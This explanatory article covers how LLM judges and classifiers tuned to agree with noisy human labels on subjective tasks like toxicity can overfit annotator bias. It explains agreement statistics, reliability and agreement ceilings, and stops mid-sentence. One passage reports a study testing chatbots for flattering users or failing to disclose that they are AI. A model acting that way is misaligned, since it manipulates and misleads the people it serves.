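# Overfitting to noisy human labels when tuning models to agree with people on subjective tasks

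## What does agreement with human labels measure?

Companies and researchers increasingly use software instead of human readers to judge whether a comment is abusive, an essay argues its case, or a chatbot answered politely. Some train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Others prompt or train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to rate the text, and call it an LLM judge. Either way, they usually check the model by comparing its ratings with people's, then adjust it until the two agree more.

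Overfitting means fitting a model to peculiarities of its data at the expense of the underlying pattern. It is unusually hard to spot on subjective tasks, where sensible people give different answers to the same question. Human labels on these tasks reflect errors, prejudices and differences of interpretation as well as the quality a developer wants to measure. A model can therefore agree more with the labels while becoming worse at measuring that quality.

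### From instructions to a tuned judge

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned LLM judges to rate chatbot replies for toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful they are. They used FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and online-shop chatbots. The rubric runs from 1 (hate speech, threats, insults) through 3 (clumsy or impolite wording) to 5 (polite and respectful). Three annotators rated each reply independently, and the rounded average of their scores became the gold label, the answer treated as correct. This average hides the individual scores. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 3 produce a gold label of 4, which no annotator chose. For categories, the usual method is a majority vote, which discards every minority label, as Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference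 Alignment*.

The judge receives the customer's message, the reply and the rubric, and outputs a digit. Janusko and colleagues used 9,615 rated replies for tuning and 1,941 others for testing. They left the language models unchanged and learned a "soft prompt", a sequence of 32 numerical vectors placed before the text. An optimiser adjusts these vectors to make the model's digits match the gold labels as closely as possible. Agreement on the test replies rose for all four models they tried. However, for each model they used the result from the better of two starting points, chosen by its score on those same test replies.

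*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice for validating an LLM judge. Evaluators collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one gold label, and take a high rate of agreement with that label as the sign of a good judge.

### What goes into a single rating

It helps to write one person's rating of one reply as a sum:

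$$\text{rating} = \text{construct} + \text{shared bias} + \text{individual reading} + \text{random noise}$$

This is a simplified version of the model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026). They treat labelling as measurement and borrow the tools that psychologists apply to test scores. Their full model has more terms, including a separate one for each annotator's general strictness, which is counted here as part of the individual reading.

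The construct is the quality the labels are meant to measure, in this case toxicity. Nearly everyone who follows the rubric will give a low score to a reply that calls the customer an idiot, because the reply is toxic.

Annotators share a bias when many of them depart in the same way from what the labels are meant to measure. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more conservative views tended to rate text in African American English as more toxic. A panel made up mostly of such annotators would consistently overrate the toxicity of harmless text in that dialect, and its members would agree with each other.

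When an item has more than one defensible answer, its labels also reflect how each annotator reads it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the name "human label variation" for this situation. Chew and colleagues give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous." In their example, one annotator labels it offensive on two separate occasions, another labels it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the answer on later review.

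Random noise is whatever would come out differently if the same person labelled the item again: a lapse of attention, tiredness, a slip of the mouse. There is a lot of it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four language tasks and then label them again two weeks later. About a quarter of the labels changed. On offensive language the annotators agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time and with one another 68.3% of the time, so much of what looks like disagreement between people also occurs within one person. (The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the figure for ordinary items is probably better.)

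If three new people from the same pool rate the reply, their labels will again reflect the construct and the pool's shared bias, but the individual readings will change with the people. If seven in ten members of the pool take a remark as an insult, that proportion is stable, but a panel of three may include anywhere from zero to three of them. The noise changes with every round of rating, even when the same people rate the reply again.

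Averaging over more annotators therefore reduces the effect of individual readings and noise, but not of shared bias. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) illustrates this reduction with hate-speech labels. Its 22 bilingual annotators repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time after at least two weeks, whereas the group's majority vote stayed the same on 88.4% of items.

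Most of the variation in human labels can come from sources other than what a benchmark is meant to measure. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analysed a benchmark in which three annotators rated emojis that LLMs had produced for a set of sentences. Of the variance among the random factors, 29.1% came from differences between annotators, 22.9% from particular annotators reacting to particular items, 32.6% from residual noise and 7.3% from item difficulty. Differences between the LLMs, which the benchmark is meant to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total variation. This kind of analysis compares annotators with each other, so it cannot detect a bias that all three share. If they all mark down the same items, the bias looks like a real difference between items.

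### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters who hardly look at the items will still agree often if one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a judge sorts 100 replies into toxic and acceptable, with these results against the gold labels:

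| | Gold label: toxic | Gold label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge: acceptable | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two agree on 85 replies, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance they would both pick "toxic" with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 and both pick "acceptable" with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so $p_e = 0.71$. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

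Correcting for chance can sharply lower measured agreement. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of them hateful. If one annotator finds it and the other marks every post as harmless, they agree on 99% of posts, but their kappa is 0. On real data, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with experts on MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers. Percent agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Some of that gap is probably because they left ties out of the percentages.

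Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two annotators, with items that only some of them saw, and with ordered scales, where confusing a 4 with a 5 should count as less disagreement than confusing a 1 with a 5. Janusko and colleagues used it for their judges and found that low agreement can have a simple cause. With a short rubric, the model Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 on toxicity, well below chance. When the researchers reversed its scores, alpha rose to 0.39, because the model had partly read the scale upside down, an error that tuning can correct without any downside.

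Correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A judge that scores every reply exactly one point below its gold label has a perfect correlation with the labels and a percent agreement of zero.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would repeat with new annotators from the same pool. Validity is the degree to which a score tracks the construct. In terms of the four parts, and assuming that they vary independently of each other, the average of $n$ annotators has

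$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{construct}} + V_{\text{bias}}}{V_{\text{construct}} + V_{\text{bias}} + (V_{\text{reading}} + V_{\text{noise}})/n}$$

where each $V$ is the variance of one part across items. The shared bias sits in the numerator, next to the construct. Take invented variances of 4 for the construct, 1 for the bias, 3 for individual readings and 2 for noise. One annotator then has a reliability of 0.50, three have 0.75 and twenty have 0.95. The correlation of the averaged rating with the construct goes from 0.63 to 0.77 to 0.87, and it never reaches 0.90 however many annotators join, because by then nearly all the remaining error is bias.

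Pursuing high reliability can reduce validity. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

Language models used as judges show even more clearly that a rater can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers, swapping the order of the answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-consistency. Yet they picked the answer in one position about 69% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

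### How teams tune a judge, and why

The simplest way to tune is to edit the prompt by hand. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggestions for improving a website were useful. It approved 43% of the suggestions that the human majority had rejected. They added one sentence to the prompt asking for more conservative judgments, and kappa with the human majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48. They compared this with the experts' kappa with one another, 0.724, which they treated as the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement any model could be expected to reach. The experts reached that level only after debating their disagreements. In the first round, when they rated independently, their kappa (a version for several raters) was 0.38.

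A program can do the editing instead. It generates many wordings, scores each one on a tuning set of labelled items and keeps the best. Teams can also put labelled examples into the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers under evaluation fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in a judge's prompt. A surplus of "yes" examples inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark, without improving agreement with people.

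Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to fit the labels. The soft prompts of Janusko and colleagues are a related but lighter method. Judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably pick up the biases and inconsistencies in those evaluations, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

Teams use model judges because human labels are slow and expensive, and they compare the judges with human annotators because readers want a reason to trust the machine. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for behaviour that can foster unhealthy attachment, such as flattering users or failing to disclose that they are talking to an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the roughly 91,000 verdicts the study needed. To justify using it, the team had six annotators label 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge agreed with the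 annotators in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). On a further 180 replies, kappa was 0.65 between the judge and the annotators and 0.73 between the annotators.

These kappas are decent evidence that the judge could stand in for one more annotator, but much weaker evidence that its verdicts track unhealthy influence. Huang and colleagues had rewritten their rubrics until the judge's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule, and the annotators were members of their research group. If the group shared a blind spot, both kappas would still be high.

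Agreement with human labels is only a proxy for judging the task well. Tuning uses only the labels, so it equally rewards matching the toxicity in a label, a prejudice the annotators share, and one tired annotator's slip. Janusko and colleagues write that their experiments cannot separate what a soft prompt learns about the task from what it learns about the annotators' habits. When they removed the rubric, the tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the toxicity labels at least as well as before, so it could learn what to call toxic from the labels alone. New labels can expose a memorised slip, because the slip does not recur. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers repeatedly revised a judge's prompt to fit 540 labelled items, and one judge's kappa fell from 0.555 on those items to 0.350 on 108 items not used in the tuning. But new labels from the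 same kind of annotator contain the same prejudice, so a judge that has learned it will score well on both the old and new labels.

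## How high can agreement with noisy labels go?

Part of every label is chance, so even a model that perfectly captured how a pool of annotators rates text could disagree with their next batch of labels. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement such a model can be expected to reach. A correlation of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the ceiling, because it is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 and excellent if the ceiling is 0.65.

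A model's maximum agreement with noisy labels is usually higher than the agreement between two people, which teams often take as the ceiling. When two people are compared, both add noise, and a model doesn't have to add any.

### The ceiling for averaged ratings

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling on agreement for models that predict the average of several people's ratings. Let $Y$ be the average rating that an item $X$ receives, and let $\hat{Y} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ be its expected rating, the average it would get from infinitely many annotators from the same pool. No model can predict $Y$ better than $\hat{Y}$ does, because the rest of $Y$ depends on who happened to rate the item and how attentive they were.

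That remainder, $Y - \hat{Y}$, averages zero for every item, so it is uncorrelated with $\hat{Y}$. The covariance of $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$ is therefore just the variance of $\hat{Y}$, and the correlation between them is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(Y)\,\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

The ceiling is the square root of reliability, which is the share of total variance that is repeatable. Any other model's expected correlation with the ratings is this ceiling multiplied by the model's correlation with $\hat{Y}$, so it cannot exceed the ceiling.

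The ceiling on a model's correlation with noisy labels is the square root of their reliability, which is easy to forget. With the invented variances used earlier (4 for the construct, 1 for shared bias, 3 for individual readings and 2 for noise), the average of three annotators has a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87. A model's correlation of 0.80 with those labels would therefore be higher than their reliability but still below the ceiling.

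Nobody observes $\hat{Y}$, but the spread of ratings within each item shows how noisy the averages are. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with variance $s_i^2$, its average has an error variance of about $s_i^2/m_i$. Cumlin subtracts the mean of these error variances over all $n$ items:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{Y}) \approx \text{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}$$

Suppose the average ratings have a variance of 0.80 across items, each item has three ratings, and the variance within an item is typically 0.60. The error variance is then 0.60/3 = 0.20, which leaves a repeatable variance of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The ceiling is √(0.60/0.80), or 0.87. The method allows some items to have more ratings or more disagreement than others. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

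The estimator assumes that raters' errors on a given item are independent. Annotators who discuss an item or see each other's scores tend to make similar errors. Their ratings are then close to each other without being close to $\hat{Y}$, so the estimated ceiling is too high. Labels that experts settle by debate, like those in the website study by Chowdhury and colleagues, violate the independence assumption.

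Cumlin tested the estimator on four datasets by randomly splitting the raters in half and treating the halves as separate studies. The halves share only $\hat{Y}$, so their averages should correlate at Var($\hat{Y}$)/Var($Y$), the square of the ceiling. Cumlin computed the squared ceiling from one half and compared it with the actual correlation between the halves.

| Dataset | Items | Squared ceiling from one half | Correlation between halves |
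|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 4,974 clips | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 1,349 films | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 20,100 clips | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 60 songs | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is good except on SOMOS. Cumlin also reports that the covariance between the halves, given the item, was below 10⁻¹⁸ on every dataset. Real ratings would have more covariance than that by chance, so the calculation probably forces it to zero, and the correlations in the table are better evidence. Both halves come from the same pool, so the test checks only the estimate of noise and would not reveal a shared bias.

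Some common alternatives do much worse. One popular method correlates the average ratings from a random half of the raters with those from the full pool. The full pool includes that half's ratings, which inflates the correlation. On SOMOS, this method gives 0.716, while two separate halves correlate at 0.297. A standard intraclass correlation, a reliability measure that assumes every item has the same number of ratings, gives 0.898 on MovieLens, where films have from 5 to 583 ratings and the halves correlate at 0.728.

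Cumlin then used the ceiling and 2,500 clips with five ratings each to diagnose DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a speech recording sounds. The last column shows the model's estimated correlation with $\hat{Y}$, which is its measured correlation divided by the ceiling.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Model ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
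| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

On bursty distortions the model's correlation falls from 0.873 to 0.392. If noisier labels were the only cause, it would have fallen to about 0.92 × 0.701, or 0.64. So noisier labels explain roughly half of the drop, and the model is also worse at judging these clips.

The ceiling is probably lower on clean clips because they all sound fairly good, which leaves less repeatable variance in the ratings relative to the noise, and not because listeners were careless. The ceiling depends on the set of items, so a test set of near-identical replies will have a low one even if the annotators are careful.

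The ceiling also depends on what people are asked to rate. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, had 304 people rate how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute, such as short hair. Ratings about women were the most reliable and ratings about non-binary people the least, with about 17 ratings per attribute in each case. A single ceiling for the whole dataset would have been too low for ratings about women and too high for ratings about non-binary people.

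### How the ceiling rises with more raters

If one rating has reliability $r_1$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has a reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the ceiling is its square root:

$$\text{ceiling}_k = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}}$$

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, applied this to very noisy ratings. Their system captions a street photograph and uses the caption to predict whether a pedestrian would perceive low, neutral or high risk there, so that it can suggest routes that feel safer. To test it, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, England. Participants imagined standing in each place and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

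The researchers split each photograph's raters into random halves 2,000 times. The halves correlated at 0.356 on average, which implies a reliability of only 0.138 for a single rating. Photographs had 7.4 ratings on average, so the ceiling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7.4 \times 0.138}{1 + 6.4 \times 0.138}} \approx 0.74$$

Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737. Their system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, a little over a third of that.

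This ceiling is rough. Most of the photographs had only about five ratings, which would put it at 0.67. The paper also gives the reliability of the averages as 0.525, whose square root is 0.725, not 0.737. With either correction, the system still reaches less than 40% of the ceiling.

The researchers also tested a replacement that had scored 0.840 on their development benchmark, where the original scored 0.584. On the Huddersfield ratings, the replacement scored 0.250, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original's score. They suggest that two quite different systems could score about the same because a shared external constraint was holding both back. That constraint can't be rater noise, since both systems are so far below the ceiling. It is more plausible, as they also suggest, that the replacement did poorly because they had trained it on 49 benchmark photographs from another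 country, taken with a different camera set-up.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, had far better labels to work with: 140 English speeches, mostly by learners, with about 80 trained raters per speech. For fluency, one rating had a reliability of 0.371 and the average of 80 had 0.979. Putting the single-rating reliabilities from both studies into the formula gives these ceilings:

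| Ratings per item | Street safety ($r_1$ = 0.138) | Spoken fluency ($r_1$ = 0.371) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The same model would therefore get very different correlations in a study with three ratings per item and in one with twenty. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of ratings per item and the ceiling alongside any correlation.

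The fluency data also show that human agreement can be far below the ceiling. Pairs of Uehara's raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, while the ceiling was 0.99. Uehara's scorer, which combines measured pauses and speech rate with an LLM's fluency score, reached 0.818 without any fitting to the human ratings, well above the typical rater but well below the ceiling.

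### The ceiling for categories

A model that must name one category per item agrees with annotators most often if it names the category that the pool of annotators favours for that item. Suppose annotators label replies toxic or acceptable, and each one independently picks the pool's majority label with probability 0.8 on every reply. Two annotators agree when both pick that label or neither does, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The best model always picks the majority label, so it agrees with a single annotator 80% of the time. In a new panel of three, at least two pick the majority label with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the model agrees with the panel's vote 89.6% of the time.

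| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa, if half the replies lean toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 0.36 |
| One person and a fresh majority of three | 73.8% | 0.48 |
| Best model and one person | 80% | 0.60 |
| Best model and a fresh majority of three | 89.6% | 0.79 |
| Best model and a fresh majority of five | 94.2% | 0.88 |

All five rows describe the same annotators and the same replies. If a paper reports 68% agreement between people and 85% agreement between its judge and a majority vote, the gap is not evidence that the judge is remarkable, because the two figures belong to different rows.

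Some published upper bounds mix up these rows. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 LLMs with human labels on 20 datasets. Where they had individual labels, they drew one person's rating at random for each item and compared these ratings with the group's combined ratings. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the average as the upper bound for a model. For ratings of machine-written recipes, the bound was a correlation of 0.65, and GPT-4o reached 0.78.

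Bavaresco and colleagues warn that their bounds are estimates, so models may sometimes exceed them. With only 52 recipes, sampling error may well have contributed. But the bound would be wrong even with unlimited data, because it measures how well one noisy person matches the group. In the example above, a person agrees 84% of the time with a majority of three that includes their own vote, while the best model agrees 89.6% of the time.

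The method comes from Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, who compared computational models with brain measurements from several people. They correlated each model with each person's data separately and then averaged the correlations. No model can score higher this way than the average of everyone's data, so that average's mean correlation with the individuals is a true upper limit. Bavaresco and colleagues scored their models against the combined ratings, so this limit does not apply to their scores.

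### Why pairwise agreement is not enough

In real data, some items are clearer than others. If a share $p$ of the annotator pool would call an item toxic, the best model agrees with a random annotator on that item with probability max($p$, 1 − $p$). The ceiling is the average of this probability over all items. One minus the ceiling is the average of min($p$, 1 − $p$), known as the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) estimate it in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*.

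This average can differ between pools in which two people agree equally often. For example, in a pool that is unanimous on 36% of replies and evenly split on the other 64%, two people agree on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of replies, as before. But the best model can only guess on the even splits, so it agrees with one person 68% of the time, and with the majority of a larger panel no more often. Pairwise agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80% against one person, and from 68% to 89.6% against a majority of three.

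This matters for how Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) corrected for disagreement among their experts in *TripScore*. They built an automatic evaluator of travel itineraries and tuned it on 1,468 pairs. Three travel experts judged each pair, choosing one itinerary or rejecting both. Any two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, and the evaluator agreed with the majority vote 60.29% of the time.

Qu and colleagues assumed symmetric noise: each expert picks the right answer with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the remaining $K - 1$ options at random. Two experts then agree with probability

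$$A_{\text{pair}} = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

With three options and 71.69% agreement, $r$ comes to 0.839. (With two options and 68% agreement it would be 0.8, as in the example above.) The evaluator's agreement with the experts depends in the same way on how often it is right itself, $r_{\text{model}}$:

$$A_{\text{model}} = r_{\text{model}}\,r + \frac{(1-r_{\text{model}})(1-r)}{K-1}$$

Solving this for an observed agreement of 60.29% gives $r_{\text{model}}$ = 0.689. Qu and colleagues conclude that the evaluator would agree with noise-free labels 68.9% of the time, about 82% of a single expert's rate.

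The corrected figure of 69% is too high because the observed 60.29% is agreement with majority votes, while $r$ is the accuracy of one expert. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts is right about 96% of the time when a majority exists. Using 0.96 in place of 0.839 lowers the corrected figure to about 62%, only slightly above the raw agreement.

The formula also treats every pair of itineraries as equally hard. As a check, Qu and colleagues predicted that all three experts would agree on 59.4% of pairs, and the observed figure was 59.0%. But a pool of pairs that varied widely in difficulty could also pass this check. If experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split between two options on the rest, all three would agree 57.5% of the time, about one standard error from the observed value. The best possible agreement with a single expert would then be 72% instead of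 84%.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

A better approach is to count the labels on each item, but with few labels per item the counts overstate how much people agree. Take the pool in which everyone picks the majority side with probability 0.8, and collect three labels per reply. All three labels will match on 52% of replies, and the other 48% will split 2–1. Treating the observed shares as the true ones gives an error rate of 0.48 × 1/3 = 16% and a ceiling of 84%, but the true ceiling is 80%. For replies on which people are evenly divided, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 75% instead of 50%.

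Ushio and colleagues prove that this bias always makes the ceiling look too high. With $m$ labels per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/$m$ where the pool leans clearly to one side, but it can shrink as slowly as 1/√$m$ near an even split. They show that it is at most 0.3 percentage points in a two-category version of an image dataset with about 50 labels per image. Subjective labels tend to come from few annotators and have many near-even splits, both of which make the bias larger.

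Asking an LLM for probabilities does not make up for a shortage of labels, because the probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still imply the wrong ceiling. Calibrated means that 15% of the items given a 15% chance of being toxic are toxic. If 15% of all replies are toxic, a model that answers "15%" every time is calibrated, but its answers imply a ceiling of 85% even if people agree unanimously on every reply. Ushio and colleagues show that one standard method, isotonic calibration, leads to the right ceiling as the data grow, provided the original probabilities rank the items correctly.

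With more categories the estimates become shakier. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined GoEmotions, a dataset in which about 3.4 people per text chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". One route to a ceiling goes through entropy, a measure of how widely the pool's labels spread. For label shares $p_y$ it is $H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$ bits, and it is zero when everyone agrees. Fano's inequality connects it to the error rate $e$ of any model on an item with $K$ possible labels:

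$$H \le h(e) + e \log_2(K-1)$$

Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities $e$ and $1 - e$. The more spread out the labels are, the larger $e$ must be.

For two categories and an 80–20 split, the entropy $H$ is 0.72 bits and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of exactly 20%. For seven categories with the same split between two of them, it gives only about 10%, because entropy measures the total spread, not how it is distributed across the labels. If the shares are known, the direct formula, one minus the largest share, is exact, so it is always at least as good. Inoshita uses the direct formula as the main bound and reports Fano's as a separate check.

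Both need the pool's true shares, and three labels per item give little information about them. In a simulation with seven equally common labels, where the true entropy is 2.8 bits, estimates from three labels per item were about 1.5 bits too low on average. Inoshita therefore compared several estimators on GoEmotions, with the emotions merged into seven groups. A standard classifier agreed with a random annotator 61.2% of the time. Treating the observed shares as the true ones put the ceiling at 74.2%. A method that fills in missing information using patterns across the whole dataset gave 62.1%, and a third estimator, designed for very small samples, gave 60.9%. The classifier is therefore 13 points below the highest estimated ceiling and slightly above the lowest.

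Inoshita checked the estimators on simulated data with a known error floor of 26.1%. With three labels per item, face-value shares underestimated the floor by 7.2 points and the small-sample estimator overestimated it by 6.4. Neither method's 95% confidence interval contained the true floor in any of 100 simulated datasets. The pattern-sharing method was nearly unbiased, but its intervals contained the true floor only 75% of the time. It might do worse on real data, because the simulated data came from the family of distributions that the method assumes.

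Inoshita claims only that at least a third of the classifier's errors on GoEmotions are unavoidable. Inoshita deliberately biased the estimate towards a high ceiling by taking the shares at face value and removing the disagreement that the noise model attributes to annotators' slips. The 3.4 labels per text are too few to tell whether the remaining errors are avoidable.

### What the ceiling depends on

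Sampling error makes the estimated ceiling uncertain even when the method is right. If two annotators agree on 68 of 100 items, the 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 59% to 77%. Under symmetric noise, the ceiling against one person could then be anywhere from 71% to 87%. A judge with 78% agreement might be well below its ceiling or well above it, which limits what a comparison on a small set can show.

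A ceiling also holds only for labels from the same people working under the same conditions. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The original labels came largely from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures. Other researchers later asked about 50 people per image to label the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise. The Bayes error estimated from these later labels is higher than a modern image model's error rate on the original labels. Crowdworkers' disagreement about toxicity would likewise be a poor guide to how well a judge could match trained moderators.

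The best answer for a model to give depends on the metric. If half the pool rates a reply 1 and the other half rates it 5, a model should answer 3 to correlate well with the average rating. Nobody chose 3, so the same answer scores zero on exact agreement with individuals. A judge limited to whole numbers, or to three risk levels like the pedestrian system, cannot quite reach a correlation ceiling that assumes finer answers. Merging categories also changes the ceiling. When Inoshita reduced the emotions from seven groups to four, the estimated ceiling rose from 61–74% to 67–77%, depending on the estimator.

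Finally, the ceiling counts the annotators' shared bias as signal. With the invented variances from earlier, the ceiling is 0.87, but a perfect measure of toxicity would correlate at only 0.77 with the average of three annotators. A model could close that gap only by learning the annotators' bias.

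## If a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other, is it overfitted?

A model may agree with people more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer random errors than they do, or because it has learned a bias that most annotators share. The agreement figures look the same in both cases.

### Why human agreement is not a limit

*Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) described a common assumption in language processing that a computer can't be expected to exceed the rate at which people agree on a classification. According to *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022), neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find evidence for this assumption. Boguslav and Cohen did find 20 systems, in six papers,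 that had exceeded the agreement between annotators, on tasks ranging from picking out medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies.

Believing that human agreement limits model performance can lead researchers to collect new data unnecessarily. Richie and colleagues give the example of researchers who collected a new dataset of word similarities in 2015, partly because models had reached human agreement on the older ones. If that agreement was not a limit, researchers could still have made progress with the older datasets.

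Richie and colleagues then simulated a simple case. Each item is a single number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution, and an annotator labels it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. An item with $x = 0$ gets a positive label half the time, and one with $x = 2$ gets one 88% of the time. Two annotators follow this rule independently, each labeling half of 1,000 training items and all of 100 test items. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, learns from the training labels and predicts the test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's kappa with an annotator averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

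The model averages out individual noise. Each training label is unreliable, but 1,000 of them are enough to show that positive labels outnumber negative ones when $x$ is above zero. The model then labels every such item positive. Each annotator departs from that rule at random on about a third of items, so annotators disagree with each other more than with the model.

This model is not overfitted. By the ceiling formula for categories, the best possible rule in this simulation agrees with one annotator on about 67.5% of items (a kappa of 0.35). The two annotators follow the same rule, so they could be one person labelling the test items twice, which means a model can agree with someone more than that person agrees with themselves.

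Human agreement correlated with model performance at 0.48 across the repetitions, which may be one reason people thought it limited how well a model could do.

A model can also agree with annotators more than they agree with each other when they make no random errors but have different thresholds. Suppose one annotator calls a reply toxic if it scores at least 40 on a 100-point rudeness scale, another does so at 60, and 20% of replies are spread evenly between those scores. The annotators agree on 80% of replies. A model trained on both will tend to learn a threshold near 50 and agree with each of them on about 90%. In the simulations, this advantage grew as the thresholds moved apart. The model may still be less accurate than one of the annotators, as it would be here if the stricter annotator's threshold were correct.

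Models do worse when annotators respond to information the model lacks. Richie and colleagues gave annotators a second variable, hid it from the model, and varied its weight from zero to half that of the first. They also varied how much the annotators' thresholds differed and the amount of random error. The model still agreed with annotators more than they agreed with each other in 26 of 27 combinations. In the exception, annotators had identical thresholds, little random error and the largest weight on the hidden variable. When the researchers made the model's answers partly random too, the number fell to 20 of 27.

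These simulations show only whether the level of human agreement limits a model's agreement with people. They cannot show that a model above that level measures anything better, because their only standard is what the annotators tend to choose. Every result would be the same if $x$ were a mixture of toxicity and dialect.

### When the model really is better

There is older evidence that a model can become more accurate than the people it learns from. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) cites a 1970 study by Goldberg in which a model trained to mimic experts' predictions outperformed the experts on new cases.

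Xu and colleagues propose a way to certify that a classifier is more accurate than the average annotator when nobody knows the correct labels. They start with an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, two of them are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. They also agree at least as often as they are both right. It follows that

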